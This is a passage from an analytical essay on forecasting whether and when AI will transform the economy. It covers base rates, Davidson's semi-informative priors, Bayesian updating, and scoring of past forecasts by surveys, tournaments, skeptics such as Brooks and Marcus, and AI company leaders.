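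Some people go further and assume that AI is already a general-purpose technology. That makes an eventual transformation almost certain, but only because a technology has to spread through the economy before anyone calls it general-purpose. Historians could classify electricity this way because they knew how it had turned out. The comparison with electricity also gives little support to a fast transformation, since electricity's gains took decades to appear.

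A third option is to compare AI with its own past. Researchers and investors were excited about AI in the 1960s, when the chatbot ELIZA appeared, and lost interest in the "AI winters" of the 1970s and 1990s. As The Economist points out, AI did not reach the last stage of the hype cycle in those decades.

The simplest way to turn such a record into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(*n* + 2). After two failed waves, the current one has a 25% chance. But a historian who divided the same decades into five waves would get 14%, and the rule gives even odds to a first attempt. The rule also treats all attempts as alike, although researchers had far less computing power in the 1960s than they have now.

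### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021) tried to fix these problems in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which funds work on the risks of advanced AI. He asked readers to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI, which Davidson defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. He then asked what probability this person should give in 2021 to AGI being built by 2036.

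Laplace's rule treats each year as one attempt. After 64 years without AGI, it gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the following year and about a 20% chance by 2036. But it implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research, which is absurd.

Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a lower figure, the "first-trial probability", which can be written as 1/*X*. In the version he preferred, the chance of AGI in the next year after *n* years without it is 1/(*X* + *n*). The chances over the next *m* years then combine to

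chance within *m* years = *m* / (*X* + *n* + *m* − 1)

With *X* = 300, *n* = 64 and *m* = 16, this is 16/379, or 4.2%. With *X* = 2 it gives Laplace's 20% again. The formula gives AGI an even chance of arriving within the first *X* − 1 years, so someone who chooses 1/300 is saying that an observer in 1956 should have expected AGI to take around 300 years, with wide uncertainty.

Davidson used four reference classes to narrow down the first-trial probability. The table applies the formula to each.

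| Reference class | Chance in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036, as of 2020 | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (conservative) to 1/50 (optimistic), and at least 1/3000 | 4.2% to 12%, and at least 0.5% | Most |
| Developments that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% | Somewhat |
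| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Below 8.9%, perhaps below 4.2% | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% | Least |

For the class of ambitious technologies, Davidson listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he lowered his conservative estimate. His figure for transformative developments assumes that there have been two in history and that they become more likely when technology advances faster. He noted that there may be no past development as large as AGI would be. The class of technologies under development in 2020 helps rule out absurdly high estimates. If scientists are working on ten transformative technologies, and the expected number to arrive in a decade is less than 0.5, none of them can have a very high chance of arriving each year.

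Calendar years may be the wrong thing to count, so Davidson also tried two other definitions of an attempt. The first was each 1% increase in the total years of work researchers had put into AI. The field seemed to be growing by about 11% a year, against 4.3% for US research as a whole, which meant more attempts per year and raised his central estimate from 4% to 8%. The second was each 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system. This definition raised the estimate to 15%, because computing was getting cheaper and AI developers were spending more on it.

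He then gave each of the three methods an initial weight of 30% and the remaining 10% to the possibility that nobody can ever build AGI. His combined estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). He wrote that he had set the weights by intuition, that his arguments from the reference classes were "fairly weak", and that other people could reasonably choose a first-trial probability three times higher or lower.

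One objection, posted with *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the model, is that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at AGI or give it a probability, so the method isn't even semi-informative. Davidson replies that AI research need not literally be a series of trials, because the formula only describes someone's uncertainty about how much effort AGI will take. That reply is enough to defend the arithmetic, but it also means that 1/300 is a judgment about how hard AGI looked in 1956, which can't be checked against any record.

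The formula can still show skeptics what their estimates imply. Davidson observed that an estimate below about 5% has to come mainly from a belief that AGI always looked likely to take hundreds or thousands of years. At the end of 2026, *n* is 70. If calendar time is the only evidence, a skeptic who gives AGI a 2% chance of arriving in the following ten years, by the end of 2036, must think that in 1956 it had only an even chance of arriving within 420 years. For an estimate of 5%, that period is 120 years. She may have other reasons for a low estimate, such as evidence that current methods are reaching their limits, but she should then state them.

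Updating Davidson's 4.2% in the same way gives 2.6% for the next ten years. The estimate is lower because six more years have passed without AGI and fewer remain in the forecast period. The model deliberately excludes AI's enormous improvement over those six years, so its output is not a finished forecast.

### Choosing between reference classes

The table lists the priors from four reference classes, but they aren't probabilities of quite the same thing. The Gartner figure has no deadline, the figure from Davidson's formula is for AGI, and the figure for AI waves is the chance that the current wave succeeds at all.

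| Reference class | Assumption | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies on Gartner's chart | Two in 200 matched electricity | 1% |
| Attempts to build AGI, counted in years | First-trial probability of 1/300, no AGI by the end of 2026 | 2.6% |
| Technologies on electricity's scale | One per century, of any kind | Below 10% |
| Waves of enthusiasm for AI | Two failures, Laplace's rule | 25% |

The highest prior is 25 times the lowest. Philosophers call this dependence on the chosen class the reference class problem, and they usually regard it as a difficulty for people who define probability as frequency. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other main interpretations, including the one that treats probabilities as personal degrees of belief, have their own versions of it. An assessor who calls the number a hunch still has to choose a reference class.

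People who are free to choose a comparison can easily pick one that favors their view. Gerard complains that supporters of Bitcoin and blockchain excuse failure by citing the hype cycle and comparing Bitcoin to the internet. AI enthusiasts do something similar if they explain every setback as another dotcom crash. But skeptics who compare AI with Web3 or carbon nanotubes have also picked technologies they already know disappointed people.

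The charge is fair against both sides, but an assessor can reduce the problem by asking each side for a rule that uses only facts available before anyone knew the outcome, such as "technologies that a tenth of adults were using within three years of launch". Whoever proposes the rule then has to accept every technology that satisfies it, including those that weaken their case. The assessor can also ask both sides to apply their rules to something neither has argued about, such as quantum computing. A skeptic who compares AI with failed fads but quantum computing with the transistor needs to explain why.

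Narrower classes are more relevant but contain fewer cases, so some disagreement will remain, and it's better to weight the classes than to pick one. Say a skeptic gives 70% weight to the Gartner class, 20% to technologies like electricity (with a base rate of 10%) and 10% to AI waves. Her prior is 0.7 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% + 0.1 × 25%, or 5.2%. An enthusiast who reverses the first and last weights gets 19.6%, so they now differ by a factor of less than four.

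Nearly half of the skeptic's 5.2% comes from the reference class she weighted least. To stay near 1%, she would have to be almost certain that the classes with higher base rates are irrelevant, and few arguments for choosing one class over another are strong enough to justify that.

### Updating from the base rate

A base rate is where a forecast starts. Say an assessor thinks AI has an 80% chance of completing the month-long software projects described earlier by the end of 2028 if transformation is near, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Success would then be four times likelier under near transformation, and failure four times likelier under the alternative. Bayes' rule gives these results:

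| Prior | If AI succeeds | If AI fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 17% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 50% | 6% |

At a prior of 5%, the odds are 1 to 19. Multiplying by four gives 4 to 19, or a probability of 4/23, which is 17%. An enthusiast who starts at 20% and a skeptic who starts at 1% can both update correctly on the same success and end up at 50% and 4%. The skeptic's 4% follows from her prior and the evidence, so it isn't a sign of stubbornness.

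She would be stubborn to keep saying 1%. People who quote the failure rate of past technologies as their current forecast for AI make this mistake, because that rate doesn't reflect anything AI has done. Three independent pieces of evidence with the same strength would raise her estimate from 1% to 39%, and a fourth would raise it to 72%. Advances in AI are rarely independent, so she should usually raise her estimate by less than that.

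Enthusiasts tend to make the opposite mistake of leaving out the prior. Someone who hears that the evidence favors near-term transformation by 4 to 1 and concludes that it is 80% likely has assumed even prior odds without noticing.

Both sides also have to avoid counting a fact twice. If an assessor chose a reference class because its technologies spread as quickly as AI, AI's rapid spread has already affected the prior and can't also count as new evidence.

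### Whether hype is a good or bad sign

Hype can be evidence that a technology will transform the economy, even if most hyped technologies disappoint people. Skeptics often treat hype as a bad sign because of those disappointments. Suppose ten of 1,000 technologies transformed the economy, and 95% of those ten attracted hype in advance, as did 10% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 95/10, or 9.5. About 108 technologies attracted hype, and between nine and ten of them were transformative. More than 90% of the hyped technologies fell short, yet hype raised the chance of transformation from 1% to nearly 9%.

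If half of the other technologies also attract hype, the ratio is 95/50, or 1.9, and hype raises the chance only from 1% to 1.9%. Hype would be a bad sign only if transformative technologies attracted it less often than the others did.

These percentages are illustrations, but Funk's article gives reasons to think that the ratio has been falling. The number of business consultants, who gain clients by promoting new technology, had grown fivefold since 1970. Entrepreneurship programs had grown from about 16 in 1970 to more than 2,000 in 2014, and technology websites and sponsored articles could keep a story in circulation long after newspapers had dropped it. With so many people paid to promote technologies, more of the unimportant ones will attract hype. Mullany's finding that major technologies can go unnoticed also lowers the ratio, by reducing its numerator. If only 60% of transformative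 technologies attracted hype in advance, and half of the others did, the ratio would be 1.2 and hype would be very weak evidence that a technology will be transformative.

More of the same publicity shouldn't much change the estimate of someone who took their prior from Gartner's chart. Every technology on the chart had already attracted attention, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Revenue from customers who keep paying might change the estimate, since it is harder to produce through promotion alone.

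### The technologies that experts wrongly dismissed

A record of disappointed hopes leaves out the technologies that succeeded despite skepticism. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine", and engineers were running nuclear power plants within about 25 years. Enthusiasts collect such quotations to show that experts underestimate new technology.

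Collections of mistaken dismissals can't show how often experts wrongly dismiss technologies. A list of five famous blunders could mean that experts were wrong 0.5% of the time, if they dismissed 1,000 technologies in the same period, or 25% of the time, if they dismissed only 20. The list would look the same either way because it leaves out technologies that failed as experts expected, which make dull stories. Lists of failed hype have the same defect. Funk mentions hyperloop, microfinance, stem cells and many others, but not how many hyped technologies did well.

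A real error rate needs a list of technologies that somebody drew up before the outcomes were known, with a record of what experts said about each one at the time. The assessor can then fill in four numbers:

| | Transformed the economy | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Experts expected it to | Correct forecasts | Failed hype |
| Experts doubted it would | Wrongful dismissals | Correct doubts |

The famous quotations belong in the lower left cell and the failed fads in the upper right. An assessor can find how often doubt is right by dividing the correct doubts by all the doubts in the bottom row. Mullany and The Economist supplied part of the data for this by starting from charts that Gartner had published in advance, but they tracked technologies, not the people who doubted them.

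### How well past futurists did

Another approach is to score people who made long-range predictions. The economist Tyler Cowen asked how good past thinkers had been at such predictions, and warned against choosing only those who became famous for getting something right. Holden Karnofsky tried to answer the question in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* because he had argued that advanced AI could make this century the most important for humanity.

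Holden Karnofsky looked at detailed predictions that the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein had made at least 30 years ahead, and often more than 50. Asimov got about half of his right, including many that weren't obvious. Clarke was right about as often, but his predictions were less impressive. Heinlein was right about 35% of the time. In the version on the Effective Altruism Forum, Karnofsky warns that these predictions were much less careful than today's forecasts about AI, so he considers the comparison unfair in many ways.

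The programmer Dan Luu came to the opposite conclusion. To avoid choosing people by their success, Luu started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and looked at those whose predictions were old enough to check. The record was "overall quite bad", in the words of a summary on the same forum, and Luu takes it as evidence against current attempts to predict the distant future. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a reply, defends Karnofsky's analysis, and its writer would score track records quite differently from Luu.

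Luu chose futurists from a Wikipedia list, which is better than starting with three celebrated writers but still selects for people who are well known. Much of the remaining dispute is about what counts as a good score. The inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed that about 86% of his predictions were right, which Luu disputes. *Assessing Kurzweil*, which reports independent ratings of his predictions, found him an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". It argues that even 30% would be far better than chance, because he was not answering yes-or-no questions. A prediction that names a specific device and the decade in which people will use it can be wrong in many ways.

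These percentages can't show whether the futurists were calibrated, because that depends on how sure they were. They also don't show that the doubters had good judgment. Someone who knew nothing about technology could have rejected every prediction and been right about half the time for Asimov and about 65% of the time for Heinlein. To learn whether informed skeptics did better, we would need to know which predictions they rejected at the time and which they accepted.

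## Scoring skeptics' forecasts of AI capability and revenue

Nobody can yet score a forecast about AI transformation by 2036. But skeptics and enthusiasts have also made smaller forecasts about test scores, competitions and company revenue, and the dates for many of those have passed. An assessor can use them to build a partial track record in three steps.

The first step is to collect every dated forecast that a person or group made, including the dull ones. People remember the wildest claims, so an assessor who works from memory will mostly score those. The best sources are surveys and tournaments in which everyone answered the same questions before anyone knew the outcomes.

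The second step is to compare the forecasts with two rules that take no insight to apply. The no-change rule predicts that a quantity will stay where it is, and the trend rule predicts that it will keep moving at its recent pace. Because test scores can't exceed 100%, it is usually better to apply the trend rule to the odds of a correct answer than to the score itself. If AI's score on a test rises from 10% to 20% in a year, a straight line gives 30% and 40% for the next two years. The odds rose from 0.11 to 0.25, a factor of 2.25, and at that pace the next two scores are 36% and 56%. The assessor should also decide how many years of data to use before seeing the result, because if a trend has recently sped up, a shorter history will predict faster change.

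The last step is to give less weight to questions that share a cause, just as an assessor gives less weight to the opinions of experts who influence each other.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, answered 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how they did on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

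Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they assigned to the actual results on three tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. MATH contains competition math problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long passages of text.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Likelihood ratio for the experts |
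|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The four outcomes weren't independent, since all of them depended on how fast language models improved. If they had been independent, an assessor could multiply the ratios, and the results would favor the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. If they reflect one cause, the assessor should take the fourth root of 65, or about 3 to 1. With a correlation of 0.5, the earlier formula for effective sample size counts them as 1.6 questions, and the ratio is about 5 to 1. Someone who began at even odds would end up 98% sure that the experts had the better view of AI if the outcomes were independent, but only 74% sure if they shared one cause.

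The experts did better than the superforecasters but still didn't do well. They gave the four outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. A contest that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt followed from 2021 to 2023 had a similar result. Sarma and colleagues report that experts and superforecasters both put far too little probability on the scores AI reached on tests such as MATH. This partly repeats the same surprise on the same test, so it adds less evidence than it seems to.

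The institute singled out these four outcomes, and the 38 questions included other indicators of AI progress, so the 65 to 1 figure doesn't measure either group's whole record. There is also reason to be cautious about the experts, who overestimated progress by more than the superforecasters did on two of the other questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

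The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology, where they expected too much progress in hydrogen. The AI and climate experts were mostly different people, but the pattern suggests that experts simply expect more progress in their own fields.

The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't beat the no-change rule or the trend rule. The institute's explanation is that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or slow-moving quantities. The no-change rule can't have done well on the AI tests, where scores rose by even more than people expected, so it's worth scoring AI questions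 separately as well as together with the rest.

The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that it also beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. An assessor should therefore give a panel's median more weight than the forecast of a single skeptic or enthusiast.

The institute had also hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose long-term views to trust. But the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Although these estimates concerned catastrophes, not economic growth, the result should discourage anyone from assuming that accurately forecasting MATH scores qualifies someone to forecast the economy of 2036.

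More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The likelihood ratio will favor the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 if he doesn't.

### The AI Digest survey

The XPT participants made their forecasts before most people had used a chatbot. More than two years later, the 421 mostly enthusiastic respondents to the AI Digest survey made forecasts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results. The table also includes the no-change rule, applied to the highest scores known while the survey was open.

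| Question | No-change rule | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
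| Americans who name advancing technology as the top US problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% |

The respondents forecast scores on the five tests well, except on Cybench, a hacking test. Some had expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores on it. The respondents' forecasts were more accurate than a forecast of no change on everything except public opinion, where they expected AI to alarm people much more than it did.

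The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks. In December 2024, while people were still submitting forecasts, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that the median forecast made before the announcement was below o3's score. Forecasts made afterward were much higher. So the people who got close to 40.7% included many who already knew o3's score, which accounted for most of the surprise.

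Flawed questions may partly explain the miss on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI doubted that they had held the score down, because other analyses suggested that only 5% to 10% of the questions were faulty. But in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit found that at least 59.4% of these problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Someone who predicted 88% may therefore have judged AI's programming skill correctly but overestimated the quality of the benchmark.

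Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Those forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time, although three questions are far too few to show much.

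Epoch AI divided this survey's respondents into those who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 and those who expected it later. The second group's forecasts were slightly more accurate over one year, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Since 90% of all respondents expected this by 2040, the second group contained very few people who would have agreed with the median LEAP expert, let alone with anyone who dismisses the idea. The survey therefore doesn't show whether skeptics forecast better than enthusiasts.

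### LEAP's question about LiveCodeBench Pro

In LEAP's fourth wave, which ran from November 20 to December 20, 2025, a broader group forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a changing set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. The question is decided by the highest score, so a later drop can't change this result.

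Benjamin Todd, a writer and LEAP panel member, gives a higher score, writing that AI reached 53% by the end of 2025 (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026).

The test is so small that the gap between 33% and 53% means less than it seems to. A reader commented on the institute's post that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A score of 53% would mean solving eight. Todd's figure may come from another set of problems or a later count. The institute named both the model and the problem set, so 33% is the better figure to use. It is still imprecise, because a system that solves five of 15 problems could have a true success rate between about 15% and 58%.

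The same reader noted that four earlier models had each solved one problem, and three between them. GPT-5.2's score is therefore five times the previous best, but the number of problems that at least one model had solved rose only from three to five. As on ForecastBench, using the best score by any model also rewards luck.

Even so, the experts' median forecast for all of 2026 was equivalent to two problems out of 15, and a model released within weeks solved five. But the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030, so many of them were not skeptical about AI's programming ability.

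### Checking Todd's comparison

Todd published his comparison in October 2026, covering the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd included his own forecasts, most of which he considers too low.

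Other data support much of this. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. He writes that it reached 40% a year early, which agrees with Epoch AI's 40.7%, and 94% by September 2026. Epoch AI corrected the test in June 2026, in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, to deal with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some of the rise may therefore come from the corrections, but his forecast was too low either way.

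Todd writes that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but that the companies had already reached $100 billion by July. News reports support this. Reuters put Anthropic above $65 billion at the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, August 2026), and the Business Times put OpenAI above $40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, August 2026). These figures are unaudited and "annualized", meaning that revenue from a recent month or so is multiplied up to a full year, so they can rise or fall quickly.

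Todd's claims about mathematics are the least secure. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd himself had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. He now writes that AI "seems to have" solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and he concedes that validation could take several years. He is less careful when he adds that AI had solved hundreds of other important problems by October. The Next Web, in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026), noted OpenAI's warning that results without machine-checked proofs could contain errors. An assessor should leave the survey question open for now, although 2054 looks very likely to be decades too late.

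Todd's ranking of the groups has less independent evidence behind it than it appears to. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the mathematical problems all test reasoning by the same few companies' models. He also cites the research group METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time. Most LEAP forecasters expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Faster training of reasoning models could explain all four results. The XPT supports his view that superforecasters were the slowest group, but in LEAP's fourth wave, experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to most questions.

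He also explains his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to its earlier pace, so he often forecast something halfway between. He had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of two points, when the odds had roughly doubled, as they do in a rise from 10% to 20%. The trend rule avoids both mistakes when applied to odds and to recent data. A skeptic in early 2025 could still have defended using the longer history, but by the end of that year, two years of faster progress had made it much harder to defend.

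One of Todd's comparisons shows how much a forecast's score depends on which question is scored. He reports that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, one of the most aggressive scenarios published. But *AI 2027* greatly underestimated revenue, projecting an annualized $38 billion for its largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

### Earlier surveys and tournaments

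Forecasts of AI progress have sometimes been close to the actual pace. In 2016 AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when 32 narrow milestones, such as writing a hit song or folding laundry, would become feasible. They gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) judged that ten of the 32 had happened by early 2023, compared with about nine implied by the researchers' answers.

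The surveyed researchers' Brier score was 0.19. Levermore recalculated it as if they had expected everything to arrive 1.5 times as slowly or 1.5 times as quickly, and either change worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, another analysis of the survey, also found that the researchers had got the overall pace "just right".

This shows little bias, but not much skill. Someone who had known that ten of the 32 milestones would happen, but not which ones, could have given each a 31% chance and scored 0.21. Levermore's judgments about which milestones had happened were partly subjective, and he put the true number between seven and 15. He also rounded most forecasts down to the nearest probability the researchers had given, which made them look more cautious than they were.

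The researchers' errors had a pattern. Compared with their forecasts, AI advanced faster in writing text and code and slower in robotics and games.

In 2023, Open Philanthropy published an analysis of 69 resolved questions from a Metaculus tournament it had commissioned in 2019. Taken together, the forecasts showed no bias toward fast or slow progress. But forecasters had underestimated AI's scores on tests and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. The analyst doubted that all these questions were relevant. For example, one measure of computing power covered supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Averaging all the questions would still have hidden these opposite errors, so assessors should report results by type of question as well as overall.

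### Brooks, Marcus and the leaders of AI companies

Surveys rarely publish the records of named people, and the best-known skeptics and enthusiasts mostly make their forecasts in essays, interviews and posts. To compare them fairly, an assessor needs to apply the same criteria to everyone. A claim should count only if the person stated an event and a date in advance, and it should be scored only once the date has passed or the event has happened. The assessor should judge the claim by its original wording and record the no-change rule's forecast beside it.

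Among skeptics, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, has done the most to make his forecasts possible to score. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He hasn't changed their wording since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that they had held up well but that he had been "a little too optimistic".

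Brooks's best prediction was that a generally accepted "next big thing" in AI would appear between 2023 and 2027 and build on already published papers. Large language models fit that description. He says he had no idea that they would be the next big thing and that he was lucky with the date.

Most of Brooks's predictions are much safer. For 13 of the 20 dates in his table on robotics and AI, he predicted only that something would happen no earlier than a given year, and for one, that it wouldn't happen before 2050. Until those dates arrive, these forecasts are the same as those from the no-change rule. Brooks also gave no probabilities, so nobody can measure his calibration. His predictions were still useful in 2018 because they contradicted the popular view that self-driving taxis and delivery robots would arrive within a few years, and they turned out to be right.

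In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from August 2026, Brooks declared seven of his predictions settled before their deadlines. One was that driverless taxis wouldn't operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He reasoned that Waymo, the leading company, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it couldn't reach 50 in 2027. He is very probably right, but under the rule he should wait for the date, just as an enthusiast should. His five newer predictions, for the years to 2036, are harder to score. He expects robots' dexterity to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands, and a robotics company could dispute that word indefinitely.

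Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, has made fewer forecasts that an assessor can score. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would "probably" be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. Marcus doubted it and offered to bet a million dollars (Marcus 2026, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*), but Musk didn't reply. In August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus made the same offer, and Musk again didn't reply.

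Marcus deserves credit for being willing to bet, and for being right about 2025. He has also set ten challenges for AI in a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage that runs to the end of 2027. In September 2026 he wrote that AI had solved "approximately zero" of them. But he is a party to the bet, which is still open, and a neutral judge should decide it when it ends.

Marcus's other dated claims are easier to satisfy. In a passage written in summer 2025 and later published in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he listed many weaknesses of language models, such as inventing facts and breaking the rules of chess. He wrote that expecting "all of them" to be solved within 24 to 36 months "beggars belief". If AI companies fix nine out of ten by mid-2028, he will still have been right. Separate forecasts for each weakness would show much more about his judgment. He also wrote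 that even 10 to 20 years wouldn't be a long time to prepare for advanced AI, but an assessor can't treat that as a forecast of when it will arrive.

Marcus's dismissals of other people's predictions should count as well. Todd says that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's recent progress in mathematics, and that Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". If mathematicians confirm the results and they match what Schmidt predicted, Marcus's dismissal should count as a failed forecast.

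Several forecasts by company leaders have also come due. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists three of them as missed: Musk's forecast for 2025, a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and a prediction by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Amodei's bigger prediction, that AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, is still open. He made it at Davos in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

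The table applies the rule to all three kinds of forecaster. It includes only Brooks's predictions about AI and robotics, and leaves out his predictions about what journalists, researchers and investors would think, because nobody can measure those opinions reliably.

| Forecaster | Claim | Result | No-change rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks | The next big thing in AI appears between 2023 and 2027 | Right | Wrong |
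| Brooks | No lab shows a chatbot with long-term context before 2023 | Right | Right |
| Brooks | Such chatbots are in use by 2025 | Wrong, in his own view | Right |
| Brooks | No lab shows a robot taking packages from a van into a house before 2025 | Right | Right |
| Brooks | No lab shows a robot that can get around almost any US home before 2026 | Right | Right |
| Marcus | AI will not be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Right | Right |
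| Musk | AI will probably be smarter than any human by about the end of 2025 | Wrong | Right |
| Amodei | AI writes 90% of code by 2025 | Wrong | Right |
| Altman | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Wrong | Right |

The skeptics' forecasts look much better than the company leaders' here, but the no-change rule did better than most of them, and only Brooks's prediction about the next big thing beat it. The table supports the conclusion that these leaders set their dates too early, but it doesn't show that either skeptic could tell which things would change. Expecting little change can also lead to bad forecasts, as it did for people in XPT and LEAP who underestimated how much language models would change.

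Brooks mostly made predictions about robots, and his main error was to expect too much of them. The researchers in the 2016 survey were also too optimistic about robotics, but they were too pessimistic about text and code. Forecasts of slow progress have therefore held up well for physical work but not for mathematics or programming.

### How a ledger of loud claims misleads

The AI Forecast Ledger collects what it calls the "loudest" public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 predictions and judged that only one of the five had come true. Because the Ledger selects for loud predictions, this result doesn't show that AI forecasts in general are right 20% of the time.

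Predictions that get a lot of attention usually get it because they are extreme. Suppose the head of an AI company makes 20 dated forecasts in a year and 12 come true. Journalists repeat the five boldest, and one of those comes true. Anyone who scores her from press coverage will calculate a success rate of 20%, when her real rate was 60%. They will also misjudge her calibration, because the coverage leaves out the cautious forecasts that would have balanced the bold ones.

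All five settled claims also predicted that AI would succeed at something. Skeptics' predictions that AI would fail have a poor record too, as Hanania points out in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*. A list of the loudest skeptical claims might give skeptics a success rate of 20% or lower, and it would be just as misleading.

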